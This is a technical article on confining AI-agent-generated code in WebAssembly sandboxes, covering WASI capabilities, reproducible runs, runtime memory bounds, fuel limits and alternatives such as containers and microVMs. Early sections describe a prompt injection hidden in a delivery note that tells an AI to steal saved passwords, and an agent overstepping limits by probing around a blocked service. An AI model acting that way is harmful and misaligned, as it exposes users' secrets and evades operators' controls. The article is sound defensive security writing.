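# Running code written by AI agents in WebAssembly sandboxes

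## What has to be confined, and the parts of a WebAssembly sandbox

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, such as one that searches a database or sends a message. Many agents also have a far more general tool that runs whatever program the model writes. WebAssembly (Wasm for short) is a portable binary instruction format whose programs can use only their own memory and the functions they receive from outside. Browsers have run it since 2017. Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) noted that developers had begun to use it outside the browser too, because it is fast and secure and one compiled file runs on any kind of machine.

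An operator who runs an agent's programs in WebAssembly can decide what access those programs get to files, the network, time and randomness. Because everything that enters a run passes through the operator's software, an auditor can later repeat the run and check whether the result is the same.

### How an agent comes to run code

Suppose a company keeps its orders in orders.csv, where each row has an order's country, its amount in local currency and a free-text delivery note. An employee asks an agent to total the orders by country, convert the totals to euros using one exchange-rate service, check a random sample of the rows, and write the result to a dated file, report.json. A language model would probably get some of the sums wrong if it did them directly as text, so it writes a program to do them.

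The software around the model handles the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and traces many of the largest gains in agents' reliability to it rather than to changes in the model. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the tools. The model replies with the text of a program, in a form the harness recognises as input for the code tool. The tool runs the program, and the harness adds whatever the program printed, or the error message if it crashed, to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another program or a final answer. On the orders job, the first program might only print the first five rows to find the column names. The second might crash on an amount with a comma where the program expects a decimal point. The fourth or fifth might produce report.json.

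This loop is hard to secure. Usually nobody has reviewed the code, because the model wrote it only seconds before it runs. The output also goes back into the model, so anything one program reads and prints can change what the next program does.

### Mistakes, planted instructions and overreach

The most ordinary source of harm is a mistake, which human programmers also make, though usually more slowly. The program might write its report over orders.csv, loop forever, or fill the disk with temporary files.

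Prompt injection means planting instructions in data that an agent reads. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable mark between them. For example, a customer could type a sentence into the delivery note telling any AI system that reads it to fetch the saved passwords on the machine and include them in its next web request. When the agent's first program prints five rows, the model reads that sentence and may follow it, which would let an outsider decide what the model's next program does.

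A capable model can also cause harm by pursuing its task beyond what its operator allowed. If the exchange-rate service is down, for example, the model could write a program that looks for rates on another server, uses a password it found in a configuration file, or probes for a way around the block. No attacker is involved, and the code may be very good, which adds to the risk.

One boundary can serve against all of these, since the sandbox acts on what a program does and has no need to know why. But they do not put the same pressure on it. A buggy program runs into a limit by accident and stops there. A capable model gets each refusal back as an error message and can write a better attempt, as many times as the harness lets the loop run. I would therefore not

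 infer, from months in which a sandbox has stopped every buggy program, that it would also stop a model working at it deliberately.

### From source text to a running program

Take the agent's first program, the one that opens orders.csv and prints five rows, and suppose the model wrote it in Rust. (Python needs a detour, because there the interpreter itself has to become the WebAssembly program.)

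A compiler turns the source text into a module, which is one unit of compiled WebAssembly code. A module's instructions can do arithmetic, branch, call functions, and read and write linear memory, a single block of bytes that the program addresses by number. No instruction opens a file, reads a clock or sends anything over a network. The format's designers left these operations out on purpose. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains that the core specification does not describe how programs interact with their surroundings, and defines only an abstract interface to the software that embeds them. So where the Rust source opens a file, the standard library calls a function named `path_open`, which the compiler records in the module as an import, a function that must come from outside. This small program needs only a few imports, including `fd_read` to read from an open file and `fd_write`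 to print.

The host is the program and machine that run the module and control what it can access. It loads the module with a runtime, such as Wasmtime, which checks the module against the rules of the format and translates it into instructions for the processor. The host then supplies a function for each import the module lists. For example, the `path_open` it supplies can open real files, always return an error, or serve a prepared copy from memory. If any import is missing, the module does not start.

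The running program is called the guest. It computes on its own until it calls `path_open`, which passes control to the host's function. That function checks whether the guest may open the file. If so, it makes the operating-system call and returns a number that stands for the open file. When the guest calls `fd_read`, the host copies the bytes of orders.csv into the guest's linear memory. When the guest prints, the host collects the text for the harness to pass to the model. If the guest tries to read an address outside its memory, the runtime stops it at once, which is called a trap.

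All of a module's input and output goes through its imports and exports (exports are the functions that the module offers to the host). *WASI 0.2 Launched* (2024), from the Bytecode Alliance, the non-profit group behind Wasmtime, concludes that whoever controls what these connect to controls the module's whole view of the outside. A host can therefore withhold a file or supply a clock that stands still. The host needs separate limits on processor time and memory, because a module can use up both without calling an import.

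### WASI and its versions

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is the standard set of imports, designed so that a module compiled for one host can run on another. The function names above come from its first version. A subgroup at the W3C, the web's main standards body, maintains WASI.

The WASI Subgroup's *WASI 0.1* describes that version as a single flat list of 45 functions, modelled on POSIX, the traditional Unix interface. It covers files, clocks, random bytes and very little networking. A guest can accept a connection but cannot open one. WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, moved to the Component Model, in which a component wraps one or more modules in typed interfaces. It also added proper sockets and HTTP, and split the flat list into separate interfaces. WASI 0.3.0 came out on June 11, 2026. According to the WASI Subgroup's *WASI 0.3*, its main addition is native asynchronous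 calls, which let components wait on slow operations and still work when chained together. Under 0.2, each component ran its own event loop, the code that decides which waiting task goes next. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* announcement, the host now runs one loop for all of them. That should help with repeatability, since the order in which tasks resume can change a result.

The WASI Subgroup's *Releases* page lists 0.3 as current, 0.2 as superseded and 0.1 as legacy, but 0.1 still has the widest support among runtimes, and most compilers and related tools outside Rust still target 0.2. If the guest in the orders job were built for 0.1, it could not contact the exchange-rate service through WASI, and the host would have to supply its own function for this.

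### Ambient authority and capabilities

Suppose the planted delivery note has worked, and the agent's next program contains a line to open the file of saved passwords in the employee's home directory.

If the harness runs this program as an ordinary process under the employee's account, the line succeeds. The program passes the operating system a path, which is only a string of characters. The operating system finds that the user who started the process may read the file, and opens it. It does not check whether the job has anything to do with passwords. Power that a program has merely because of the account it runs under is called ambient authority. Mozilla points out that this arrangement made sense when several people shared a machine and needed protection from each other, but the bigger danger now is that code harms the person running it. Its example was a software library whose new maintainer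 is malicious. An agent raises the same problem more often because it produces new code every few seconds.

Under WASI the line fails because, to open a file, the guest has to pass a descriptor it already holds for a directory, plus a path within that directory. The descriptor is a number that refers to an entry in a table, which the runtime keeps where the guest cannot write to it. Before the run, the host opened the folder containing orders.csv and put it in the table, which makes that folder a preopened directory. The guest has no descriptor for the home directory and no function that would produce one. If it tries a number that has no entry in the table, it gets an error. Such a descriptor is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it.

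The source code hardly has to change for this. The program can still open "orders.csv" by name, and library code inside the module matches the name to a preopened directory. (Paths that climb out of the directory need rules of their own.)

Components make the grants easier to inspect. According to the WASI Subgroup's *Security*, each kind of access in a WASI 0.2 component is a separate import, so a reviewer can tell from the file whether the program can use the network before running it. The import list does not show which folders or servers the program can reach, because the host decides that when it sets up the run.

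The same page claims that these guarantees hold regardless of what the host process is allowed to do, and that this makes WASI stronger than the usual isolation between processes. That is a fair description of the design, but the runtime normally runs inside the host process with all of that process's rights, so a flaw in the runtime could give the guest access that the design withholds. The risk of such a sandbox escape is the reason to consider a second barrier around the runtime, such as a container or a small virtual machine.

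Careless grants of access can defeat a sandbox even if it has no flaws. Mozilla concedes that a host can put every capability into the sandbox and be no better off, and an operator who preopens the whole home directory for convenience does roughly that. Capabilities also don't restrict what a guest uses its access for. A guest that may read the orders and contact the exchange-rate service can include the orders in its request to that service.

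### Why an auditor wants runs to repeat

Execution is deterministic if the same program with the same inputs always gives the same steps and the same outputs. This helps if, for example, somebody disputes the total for France in report.json six weeks after the run. The agent's own account is weak evidence, since a model can describe its work wrongly. But if execution is deterministic and the harness kept the program and all its inputs, an auditor can rerun the program and compare the two reports byte by byte. A match shows that this program produces this report from these inputs. If the reports differ, someone altered a file or the program received an input that the harness didn't record. The auditor can also delete one suspicious row, rerun the program, and know that any change in the total comes from that row.

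Ordinary programs often fail this test because they use clocks, random numbers and networks. WebAssembly makes the test easier to pass, since programs get all of these through imports. Its instructions are also mostly predictable. WebAssembly's *Security* says that applications "generally execute deterministically with limited exceptions". One recent exception is a group of vector instructions, added in version 3.0 of the format, which process several numbers at once and may give different results on different implementations in certain edge cases. WebAssembly's *Wasm 3.0* (2025) presents a deterministic profile to address this.

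The model may write two different programs when given the same request twice, and the sandbox doesn't change that. An auditor can repeat the run of a particular program only if its text was saved, so the harness has to keep every program the model wrote, including the ones that crashed.

### What the orders job needs

WASI has six main interfaces, and the orders job can be set against them one by one.

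| Interface | The job needs | The job does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | To read orders.csv and create report.json | To change orders.csv, or to see any other file |
| HTTP | To send requests to one exchange-rate service | Any other address, or incoming requests |
| Sockets | Nothing | Direct network connections and name lookups |
| Clocks | Today's date | Precise timing |
| Random | Enough random numbers to pick the sample | Numbers fit for making encryption keys |
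| Command line | Standard output, for messages to the model | Environment variables, which often hold passwords |

It also needs some memory and a few seconds of processor time. It does not need to start other programs, and none of the six interfaces offers a way to do so.

The host can refuse most of the right-hand column without losing anything. The left-hand column is harder, especially the exchange rates, the sample and the date. If the agent's final program runs on Monday and again on Tuesday with the same orders.csv, the two reports will have different dates, probably use different rates and very likely check different rows. An auditor who has only the two files cannot tell these innocent differences from tampering. However, all three values reach the guest through the host, so the host can fix them in advance or record them.

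## Choosing the sandbox and getting the agent's language to run in it

Docker, a tool for running containers, is the most common way to isolate an agent's code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes the typical container as an Ubuntu Linux system in which the model has a terminal, can run any command and can use the network. WebAssembly offers much less. Operators choose it to restrict access more narrowly and make runs easier to repeat, but they first have to check that the agent's programs will run in it.

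### What separates guest from host

The lightest choice is a restricted interpreter, a program that reads and runs source code but leaves out operations that could do harm. Monty, which the software company Pydantic wrote from scratch in Rust, runs a subset of Python. The code it runs has no access to files or the network except what the host provides. Monty runs in a helper process on the host machine, and Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* warns that escaped code would control that process, with all the operating-system rights of the application that started it.

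WebAssembly puts a barrier below the language, which still holds if an interpreter inside the module has a flaw.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, such as their own folders and network settings. These processes run ordinary Linux programs, which access files and connections through system calls, or requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can be enough to let a program escape. For this reason, Podala Narasimha (2026) argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that code written by agents needs stronger isolation than a standard container provides.

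gVisor puts another kernel in between. This one runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls itself, which leaves the guest much less of the host's kernel to attack. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under it.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features isolate it from the host. Firecracker, on which Amazon built its Lambda service, starts microVMs, and Kata Containers uses them to run containers. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents an operating system for small virtual machines, calls this kind of isolation the gold standard for cloud security and argues that WebAssembly services sacrifice security and compatibility to start quickly. The paper is promoting its own system, but its point about security is fair where the WebAssembly runtime shares a process with the host's own data.

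The options rank differently on how finely they can control access. A host gives a container or virtual machine access by attaching folders, disks and network connections. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock* that none of the usual tools can by itself allow one path on a web server and refuse another. A WebAssembly host can, because its own function receives the full address of each web request.

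### How fast each one starts

In September 2026, Pydantic timed how long several sandboxes on one Apple computer took from receiving a request for a new sandbox to returning the answer to 1 + 1. Monty took 0.8 milliseconds (ms). CPython, the standard Python interpreter, took 16 ms in Wasmtime. A Docker container took 195 ms, and a sandbox at the hosting service Daytona took 1,500 ms. Pydantic sells a commercial version of Monty, and the test favored Monty somewhat because the application had already started Monty's helper process, while the others started from nothing. Including that step, Monty still took only 5 ms.

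The 16 ms for WebAssembly excludes the time needed to compile the interpreter to machine code, which Pydantic had done beforehand. When Wasmtime had to compile it at the start of the run, the figure rose to about 340 ms. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with Rust programs. Wasmtime started an empty function in 5.6 ms on average, against 94 ms for Firecracker, but it took 188 ms to start an image-processing function that Firecracker started in 96 ms. For agents that write Python or JavaScript, the operator can avoid most of this delay by compiling the interpreter once and reusing it for every later program.

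Start times for microVMs vary widely between tests, so comparisons within one test are much safer than comparisons between tests. In the tests by Fiasco and colleagues, each Firecracker machine held a unikernel, which is one program joined to the few parts of an operating system it needs. In the *Nanvix* tests, Firecracker had to boot Linux, set up a network and answer a web request, which took 1,055 ms at the median. Starting from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, cut this to 69 ms. gVisor took 161 ms at the median in the same tests, but its slowest one per cent of starts took more than a second. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), written by the developers of a competing system called Edera, timed the complete start of a container: 572 ms for Docker, 684 ms for gVisor, 1,913 ms for Kata and 2,422 ms for Firecracker.

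Differences in start time matter less the longer a job runs. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that start times differed more than a hundredfold across hosted sandboxes, containers and cloud virtual machines. On the heaviest of its three workloads, however, the gap between a cloud virtual machine and a hosted sandbox shrank to about 1.9 times.

Fetching packages, the libraries a program loads, can take longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image, the file with all its software, was not yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with three Python packages. Operators can only partly prepare for this. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported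 new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the last.

| Sandbox | What separates guest from host | Measured start | What runs unchanged | How finely the host can grant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter (Monty) | The interpreter's own code | Pydantic: 0.8 ms with a helper process ready, 5 ms without | Programs within its subset of Python | Each host function and folder |
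| WebAssembly (CPython in Wasmtime) | The runtime's control of memory and imports | Pydantic: 16 ms compiled beforehand, 340 ms compiled at the start | Most plain Python; no subprocesses, and native extensions only if someone has built them for WebAssembly | Each host function and folder |
| Container (Docker) | The host's kernel | Pydantic: 195 ms; *Goldilocks Isolation*: 572 ms | Nearly all Linux software | Folders and network connections |
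| Container with gVisor | A kernel that runs as an ordinary program | *Nanvix*: 161 ms; *Goldilocks Isolation*: 684 ms | Most Linux software, with trouble for some build tools | Folders and network connections |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | A separate kernel and the processor's virtualisation features | *Nanvix*: Firecracker 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a snapshot; *Goldilocks Isolation*: Firecracker 2,422 ms, Kata 1,913 ms | Nearly all Linux software | Disks, folders and network connections |

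### Why a barrier inside the language is weak

The history of vm2 is a reason for caution about the option in the top row. vm2 is a library for running untrusted JavaScript in Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside the browser. It runs the guest's code in the same process and JavaScript engine as the host application, and separates their objects with proxies, which are stand-ins that intercept every use of an object. The guest is contained only if the proxies cover every route from a guest object to a host object, and JavaScript has a very large number of such routes.

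Attackers and researchers have kept finding gaps in vm2. The package manager Yarn's *vm2* page still shows an old notice that the library had critical security issues and was no longer maintained, though development later resumed. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a dozen critical vulnerabilities in the library, including one that bypassed the patch for a 2023 flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) records a full escape on Node.js 25 that let the guest run commands on the host without any help from the host's code.

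The vm2 project warns users to expect new bypasses and never to make vm2 their only defence, and it recommends stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. vm2 also can't reliably stop a runaway program. Its time limit works only on some kinds of code, and one of its two modes has no effective limit.

Monty does not have this exact weakness, because the guest and host exchange messages between processes and the guest never holds one of the host's Python objects. But Monty's interpreter, which is young software, is still the only thing that stops the guest from using the helper process's permissions.

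Moving the JavaScript engine into a WebAssembly module limits what an attacker can gain from a flaw in the engine. The guest can directly reach only bytes in linear memory, and no chain of references leads from there to the host's objects. A guest that takes over the whole engine gains only the module's memory and existing imports. To get further, it needs a flaw in the WebAssembly runtime or in one of the host's functions.

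### Putting an interpreter inside the module

Agents mostly write Python, JavaScript and shell commands. Rust compiles directly to WebAssembly, but Python and JavaScript are harder to run there. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) explains that programs in both languages can build new source code and execute it as they run, so they need a full interpreter at runtime. The operator therefore compiles the interpreter to WebAssembly, and the interpreter reads the agent's program as text.

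Using an interpreter also makes the module's import list less informative, because the list belongs to the interpreter and is the same whether the program adds two numbers or searches for passwords. The host therefore has to limit what the program can do by choosing what to connect to those imports.

**CPython on WASI** comes closest to the Python that models are trained on. The build that Pydantic tested includes the standard library and takes up about 54 MB. Packages written purely in Python work if the host puts them in a folder that the guest can read. Many popular packages, including NumPy and pandas, also contain native extensions, which are parts written in a language such as C and compiled for a particular kind of machine. Someone has to rebuild each extension for WASI. In this build, opening a socket, starting a subprocess (another program) or starting a thread (a second line of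 execution within the same program) raises an error. The module `ctypes`, which lets Python call C libraries, does not load. Without sockets the guest cannot download packages, so the host must install them before the run. CPython's own support for WASI 0.2 is still in progress, according to WASI's *Language support*, but a separate tool, componentize-py, already turns Python programs into components for that version.

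**Pyodide** is also CPython compiled to WebAssembly, but for an environment that runs JavaScript, originally the browser. Almost all libraries are available for it, including NumPy. Its isolation is weaker because Python code in Pyodide can run arbitrary JavaScript in the surrounding environment, so a server has to rely on whatever confines that environment. Pydantic ran it in Deno, a JavaScript runtime that can restrict access to files and the network, and found memory limits hard to enforce there. Starting a new sandbox took 2,700 ms. Once Pyodide was running, ten short commands took 35 ms, against 180 ms for CPython on WASI, which had to start a new interpreter each time.

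**MicroPython** is a small version of Python for microcontrollers. Willison got it into a 362 KB WebAssembly file. It has only a small part of the standard library, so a model that writes code for the full library will produce programs that fail at first.

**QuickJS** is a small JavaScript engine written in C. It runs the standard language but doesn't provide Node.js's file functions or its huge collection of packages, which some programs depend on. *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (Lovell, 2026) describes a QuickJS sandbox in which a script initially cannot read a file, make a network request or install a package.

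Shell commands are the worst fit for a WebAssembly sandbox because a shell mainly starts other programs, and WASI has no interface for that. A harness can give the model a few built-in replacements, such as a function that lists files, but a line that chains `grep`, `sort` and a compiler will not run.

WebAssembly also runs code somewhat more slowly after startup. Fiasco and colleagues found that a calculation in compiled Rust took 162 ms in Wasmtime and 151 ms in Firecracker, while image processing took 149 ms in Wasmtime and 101 ms in Firecracker. An interpreted program is slowed by both WebAssembly and its interpreter. Nobody would notice the delay when totalling a few thousand orders, but it could rule out WebAssembly for training a statistical model, particularly since Python's fast numerical packages rely on native extensions and often on threads.

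### Working designs from 2026

Willison, who develops open-source data tools, released his MicroPython sandbox in June 2026 as an alpha package named micropython-wasm. It installs like any other Python library and uses Wasmtime to run the WebAssembly module. The module starts the interpreter, runs one program and stops, so an agent's variables would normally be lost between programs. Willison avoids this with a loop inside MicroPython that calls a host function to get the next piece of code, executes it, returns the result through another host function and waits for more. On the orders job, the agent's second program could then use rows that the first had already loaded. However, an auditor would have to replay the whole session in order, because the second program depends on the first.

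A coding agent wrote the 78 lines of C that connect MicroPython to the host's functions. The C runs inside the guest, so a flaw in it cannot damage the host's memory, but it could still give wrong results or let a script call host functions with unexpected arguments. The host has to check those arguments anyway. Willison, who says he is no C programmer, argues that the worst a fatal flaw in the C can do is make the run fail, which seems to understate the risk. He also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not managed to. One model's failure against one plug-in is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, and Willison does not recommend the package to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

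LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, uses QuickJS inside WebAssembly to run short scripts that an agent uses to direct other agents. Lovell contrasts this with a full remote container, where the operator starts with broad access and removes parts of it. In the QuickJS sandbox, the script starts with only the bare language, and the host adds functions one at a time. For example, the function that starts another agent can limit how many run at once.

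The design also handles approvals that take hours or days. When a script calls a function that needs a person's consent, the host saves the interpreter's linear memory and restores it once the answer arrives. Pydantic reports that a paused CPython on WASI cannot be saved this way. The likely reason for the difference is that LangChain's script waits on an asynchronous call, so QuickJS can return control to the host with all its state in linear memory. CPython would probably stop halfway through a function, and the runtime keeps its position in that function outside linear memory. LangChain still labels both of its published packages experimental.

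*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, a system that gives the guest even less access to the host. A model writes a small program that uses an online service, and the program runs in WebAssembly with a single host function for calling the service's operations. Because every effect passes through that function, the host can recognise a write that already succeeded and avoid repeating it when a corrected version of the program runs. If repairs keep failing, the model goes back to calling the operations one by one.

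Monty can itself run inside WebAssembly, which gives the restricted interpreter the outer barrier it lacks. *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes two versions that Willison had a coding agent build in February 2026, one that JavaScript loads directly and one that runs within Pyodide. Both were browser demonstrations rather than server products. Monty did not support classes at the time. It now does, with restrictions, but it still has no third-party libraries. Willison thinks such gaps matter little, because a model that gets an error message about a missing feature can rewrite its program without it. His later *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026), for which Claude Code examined the software, found that unsupported features generally fail cleanly. Rewriting works only if a simpler program can do the job, so it does not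 help when a task requires a library that Monty cannot load.

Monty can also limit the time and memory a program uses. In an example from Pydantic's *Monty*, a program asks for a string of a trillion characters and gets an error before the interpreter tries to allocate it. These limits are off until the operator sets them.

### The orders job and a large repository

The choice of sandbox usually depends on whether the agent's programs must start other programs or load native extensions that nobody has built for WebAssembly. Work that requires either belongs in a container or a microVM. For other work, WebAssembly is a good choice if the operator wants to limit access narrowly or repeat runs exactly, but a poor one if the only aim is to run whatever the model writes at the first attempt.

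The orders job suits CPython on WASI, because Python's standard library can handle its files, sums and random sample. MicroPython is a worse choice, because the model might have to write its own CSV reader and could get it wrong. Sockets do not work in this build, so the simplest way to supply the exchange rates is for the host to fetch them before the run and put them in a file. The harness should tell the model that pandas is missing, since a model asked to total a table by country may well try it first.

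Startup speed hardly matters here. Five programs at 16 ms each take 80 ms to start in WebAssembly, and five new Docker containers would take about a second, but even that is short compared with the time the model needs to write the programs. The stronger reason to use WebAssembly is that it makes the run easier to repeat. In a container, programs normally get time and randomness from the kernel, and fixing those values takes extra tooling.

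Now suppose the employee asks an agent to fix a bug in a large software repository, build the program and run its tests. The agent will need a shell, version control, a compiler, a package installer and a test runner. Wang and Zheng describe coding agents that run commands such as `npm install` and `pytest` dozens of times a minute. Almost all of these tools start other programs, and the tests may need threads, local network connections or a database. An operator could in principle port all of this to WebAssembly, but that would mean rebuilding much of Linux for one repository, and the next would need different tools.

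The operator then chooses among the lower rows of the table. An ordinary container runs the tools at nearly full speed, but it exposes the host's kernel directly to package scripts and test files, which are code from strangers. gVisor reduces that exposure but slows builds heavily. *Goldilocks Isolation* reports that Edera compiled the Linux kernel 5% slower than Docker, 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. The study's Firecracker set-up could not complete the test because it could not provide enough memory. A microVM is therefore not necessarily faster than gVisor for builds, and the operator should time the actual repository on both.

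For a repository that takes outside contributions, a microVM with the common packages already installed is a reasonable default. It has a real Linux kernel, so it avoids the subtle system call differences that Wang and Zheng say cause problems for build tools under gVisor. Its startup time of one or two seconds is negligible in a ten-minute build if the agent keeps the same microVM for the whole task instead of starting a new one for each command.

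Sandlock is a lighter alternative for a developer's own laptop, where virtual machines may be unavailable. It runs ordinary Linux programs under kernel rules that limit which files and connections they can use. It doesn't need administrator rights and starts in about 6 ms. Wang and Zheng say it isn't meant to withstand attacks that exploit kernel flaws, so it suits a repository whose contributors the developer mostly trusts.

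An agent can use more than one sandbox within a task. It could build and test the repository in a microVM, then run a short WebAssembly program that reads the test results and writes a summary. The microVM would have run strangers' code, so the WebAssembly program should treat the results file as untrusted input.

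## How the runtime confines a program, and the limits to set

In the orders job, the guest is CPython compiled to WebAssembly and running in Wasmtime. Wasmtime confines the guest to its own memory without any configuration. However, by default it lets a guest run forever and use up to 4 GiB of memory, so the operator has to limit both.

### From bytes to a running guest

When Wasmtime receives a module, it first validates the code. WebAssembly instructions work on a stack of typed values. For example, `i32.add` takes two 32-bit integers off the stack and puts their sum back. The validator goes through each function once, without running it, and tracks the type of every value on the stack. It rejects the whole module if an integer addition would receive a floating-point number, or if a call refers to a function that doesn't exist. Validation can't show whether an address will fall inside memory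 or whether a loop will end, because both can depend on values that exist only when the program runs.

The host can make validation stricter by switching off newer parts of the format that the interpreter doesn't need, such as 64-bit memories and the shared memory that threads use. Wasmtime will then reject any module that uses them. Its source file *config.rs* defines and documents these settings.

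After validating a module, Wasmtime uses its compiler, Cranelift, to translate the functions into machine code. To save start-up time, an operator can compile the interpreter in advance and store the machine code in a file. Wasmtime does not validate the WebAssembly again when it loads that file. agent-sandbox, a Rust library that runs command-line tools for agents in Wasmtime, has to mark the loading step as unsafe in its code, and justifies it with a comment that its own build produced the file. Anyone who can change such a file can run any machine code in the host process, so the operator must keep it out of every folder that a guest can write to. A host that only runs a stored interpreter can use a build of Wasmtime without a compiler.

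Wasmtime then instantiates the module. It sets up the linear memory, copies in the module's initial data, fills its table of functions and connects its imports. All of this belongs to a store, the object that holds one run's state and limits. The host then calls the module's start function, and the guest runs as machine code until it finishes, exits or traps. After a trap, the host gets an error and the guest cannot continue. Files the guest has already written to are not restored, so a trap can leave a partly written report.json.

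In the orders job, Wasmtime validates and compiles only the interpreter, since the agent's Python text is just data in linear memory.

### How an address stays inside the memory

A pointer in the guest is a 32-bit index that counts bytes from the start of linear memory. Each load or store instruction also contains a fixed offset, which the runtime adds to the index. It then adds the base, the real address at which the memory starts and which the guest never sees:

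real address = base + index + offset

An access to *n* bytes is valid if index + offset + *n* is no larger than the current size of the memory.

Suppose the memory has grown to 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes) and starts at real address 1,099,511,627,776. The guest loads 4 bytes at index 1,000,000 with an offset of 8. The access ends at 1,000,012, which is inside the memory, so the processor reads from real address 1,099,512,627,784. If a bug changes the index to 70,000,000, the access would end at 70,000,012, about 2.9 million bytes past the end of the memory, so the guest must trap.

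On 64-bit machines, Wasmtime usually relies on the processor's memory protection instead of comparing the numbers before every access, because the comparisons would slow programs down. By default it reserves 4 GiB of address space for each linear memory, followed by a 32 MiB guard region. Reserving address space uses addresses but no physical memory. In the example, the guest can use the first 64 MiB, and the operating system has marked everything after that as inaccessible. The bad access therefore causes a processor fault. The operating system reports the fault to Wasmtime, which checks that it came from guest code and turns it into a trap.

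The guard region is necessary because the index alone can reach the end of the 4 GiB, and the offset can take the sum further. With the largest possible index and an offset of 20 MiB, the access lands just under 20 MiB past the reservation, inside the guard. An offset above 32 MiB could jump over the guard, so Cranelift inserts an explicit check for those instructions, which are rare. According to Wasmtime's *tunables.rs*, which sets the defaults, the 20 MiB figure comes from SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox, and was the largest offset in a big collection of modules. Wasmtime rounded it up to the next power of two, 32 MiB.

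A 64-bit memory still needs explicit bounds checks, because its index can refer to any address in the process and no reservation could cover them all. A guard region makes some of these checks unnecessary. If the guest reads at x + 8 and x + 16, one check on x is enough, because a small overshoot lands in the guard region. Wasmtime disables 64-bit memories by default and warns that its support for them has had little use, and the orders job doesn't need them.

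Wasmtime also puts a guard region before the memory, solely to limit the damage from compiler bugs. A guest never reaches this region unless the compiler has a bug. The *Security* page of Wasmtime's documentation gives its size as 2 GB, but the current code uses 32 MiB on each side of the memory. An operator who wants the larger guard has to set it.

### Where the program can jump

In a native program, the stack holds both data and return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function ends. A write past the end of an array can overwrite a return address and make the program jump to an unintended location. WebAssembly keeps return addresses outside linear memory, and no instruction can read or write them.

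A branch within a function can go only to the start of an enclosing loop or the end of an enclosing block, so the validator can identify every possible target. An ordinary call names its function in the instruction. An indirect call chooses the function at run time, as interpreters written in C constantly do. The guest supplies an index into the table of functions, and the runtime checks that the entry exists and that its function takes and returns the types the call expects. If the table has 5,000 entries and the guest calls number 6,000, the call traps. The call also traps if entry 12 takes a floating-point number and the guest passes two integers. But if entry 12 is the wrong function and has the right type, the call goes ahead.

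### What a guest can still do to itself

The memory checks block access outside linear memory but don't protect the objects inside it from one another. If a bug in the interpreter's C code lets an overlong delivery note run past the end of its buffer, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next, perhaps the amount of a French order. Every address is valid, so nothing traps, and report.json contains a wrong total. The indexes for indirect calls are also stored in linear memory, so overwriting one can make the program call a different function of the same type.

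Bounds checking stops only the accesses that leave linear memory. Buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already given back, can still occur inside linear memory. The claim that bounds checking prevents these errors is therefore too strong. It comes from LLM WASM Sandbox, a package that uses Wasmtime to run Python and JavaScript written by language models.

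An attacker who corrupts a guest's memory can make the guest call any of its imports with any arguments. This adds little risk if the agent's program is already hostile, since that program could call the imports itself. It matters more when the program is harmless but processes hostile data, because a bug in the interpreter could let the data's author make the same calls.

The host's functions have to check every argument. In agent-sandbox, for instance, the guest requests a web page by passing the host the position and length of its request in linear memory. Before copying the bytes, the host's function confirms that neither number is negative, that adding them does not overflow, and that the request ends inside the memory.

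### Counting instructions with fuel

An infinite loop breaks none of these rules. Wasmtime can stop one by counting instructions or watching a timer, but both methods are off by default.

Fuel is a counter that the host fills before the run. When the host enables fuel metering, Cranelift adds code that subtracts the fuel used by each instruction the guest executes, and the guest traps when the fuel runs out. Most instructions use 1 unit, with exceptions such as `nop`, which does nothing. A new store has no fuel, so the host has to add some before running anything.

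Suppose a loop in a compiled program adds up the order amounts and uses 12 units of fuel per row. It uses 48,000 units for 4,000 rows, so a limit of 100,000 is more than enough. If a bug makes the loop endless, the first 8,333 rounds use 99,996 units and the fuel runs out in the next round. The program stops at the same point every time, however fast or busy the machine is.

Python needs a much larger budget because the interpreter executes many WebAssembly instructions for each step of the program. LLM WASM Sandbox estimates that converting 10,000 CSV rows to JSON takes about 50 million units, or 5,000 per row. At that rate, 4,000 orders would take 20 million. Loading Python's `csv` and `json` modules adds less than 10 million for each. The package's default budget of 2 billion is therefore about fifty times what the job needs, excluding interpreter startup.

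The fuel limit must also cover importing third-party libraries. The package's documentation estimates that the first import of `tabulate`, which prints neat tables, uses about 1.4 billion units of fuel. Its sample settings for code from a language model allow only 500 million, so a program that imported `tabulate` would run out before reading any orders. The estimates are also rough. For `openpyxl`, which handles Excel files, the same documentation gives 5 to 7 billion in one place and 3 to 5 billion in another. So operators should run some typical programs with a high limit, measure how much fuel they use, and set the working limit a few times higher than that.

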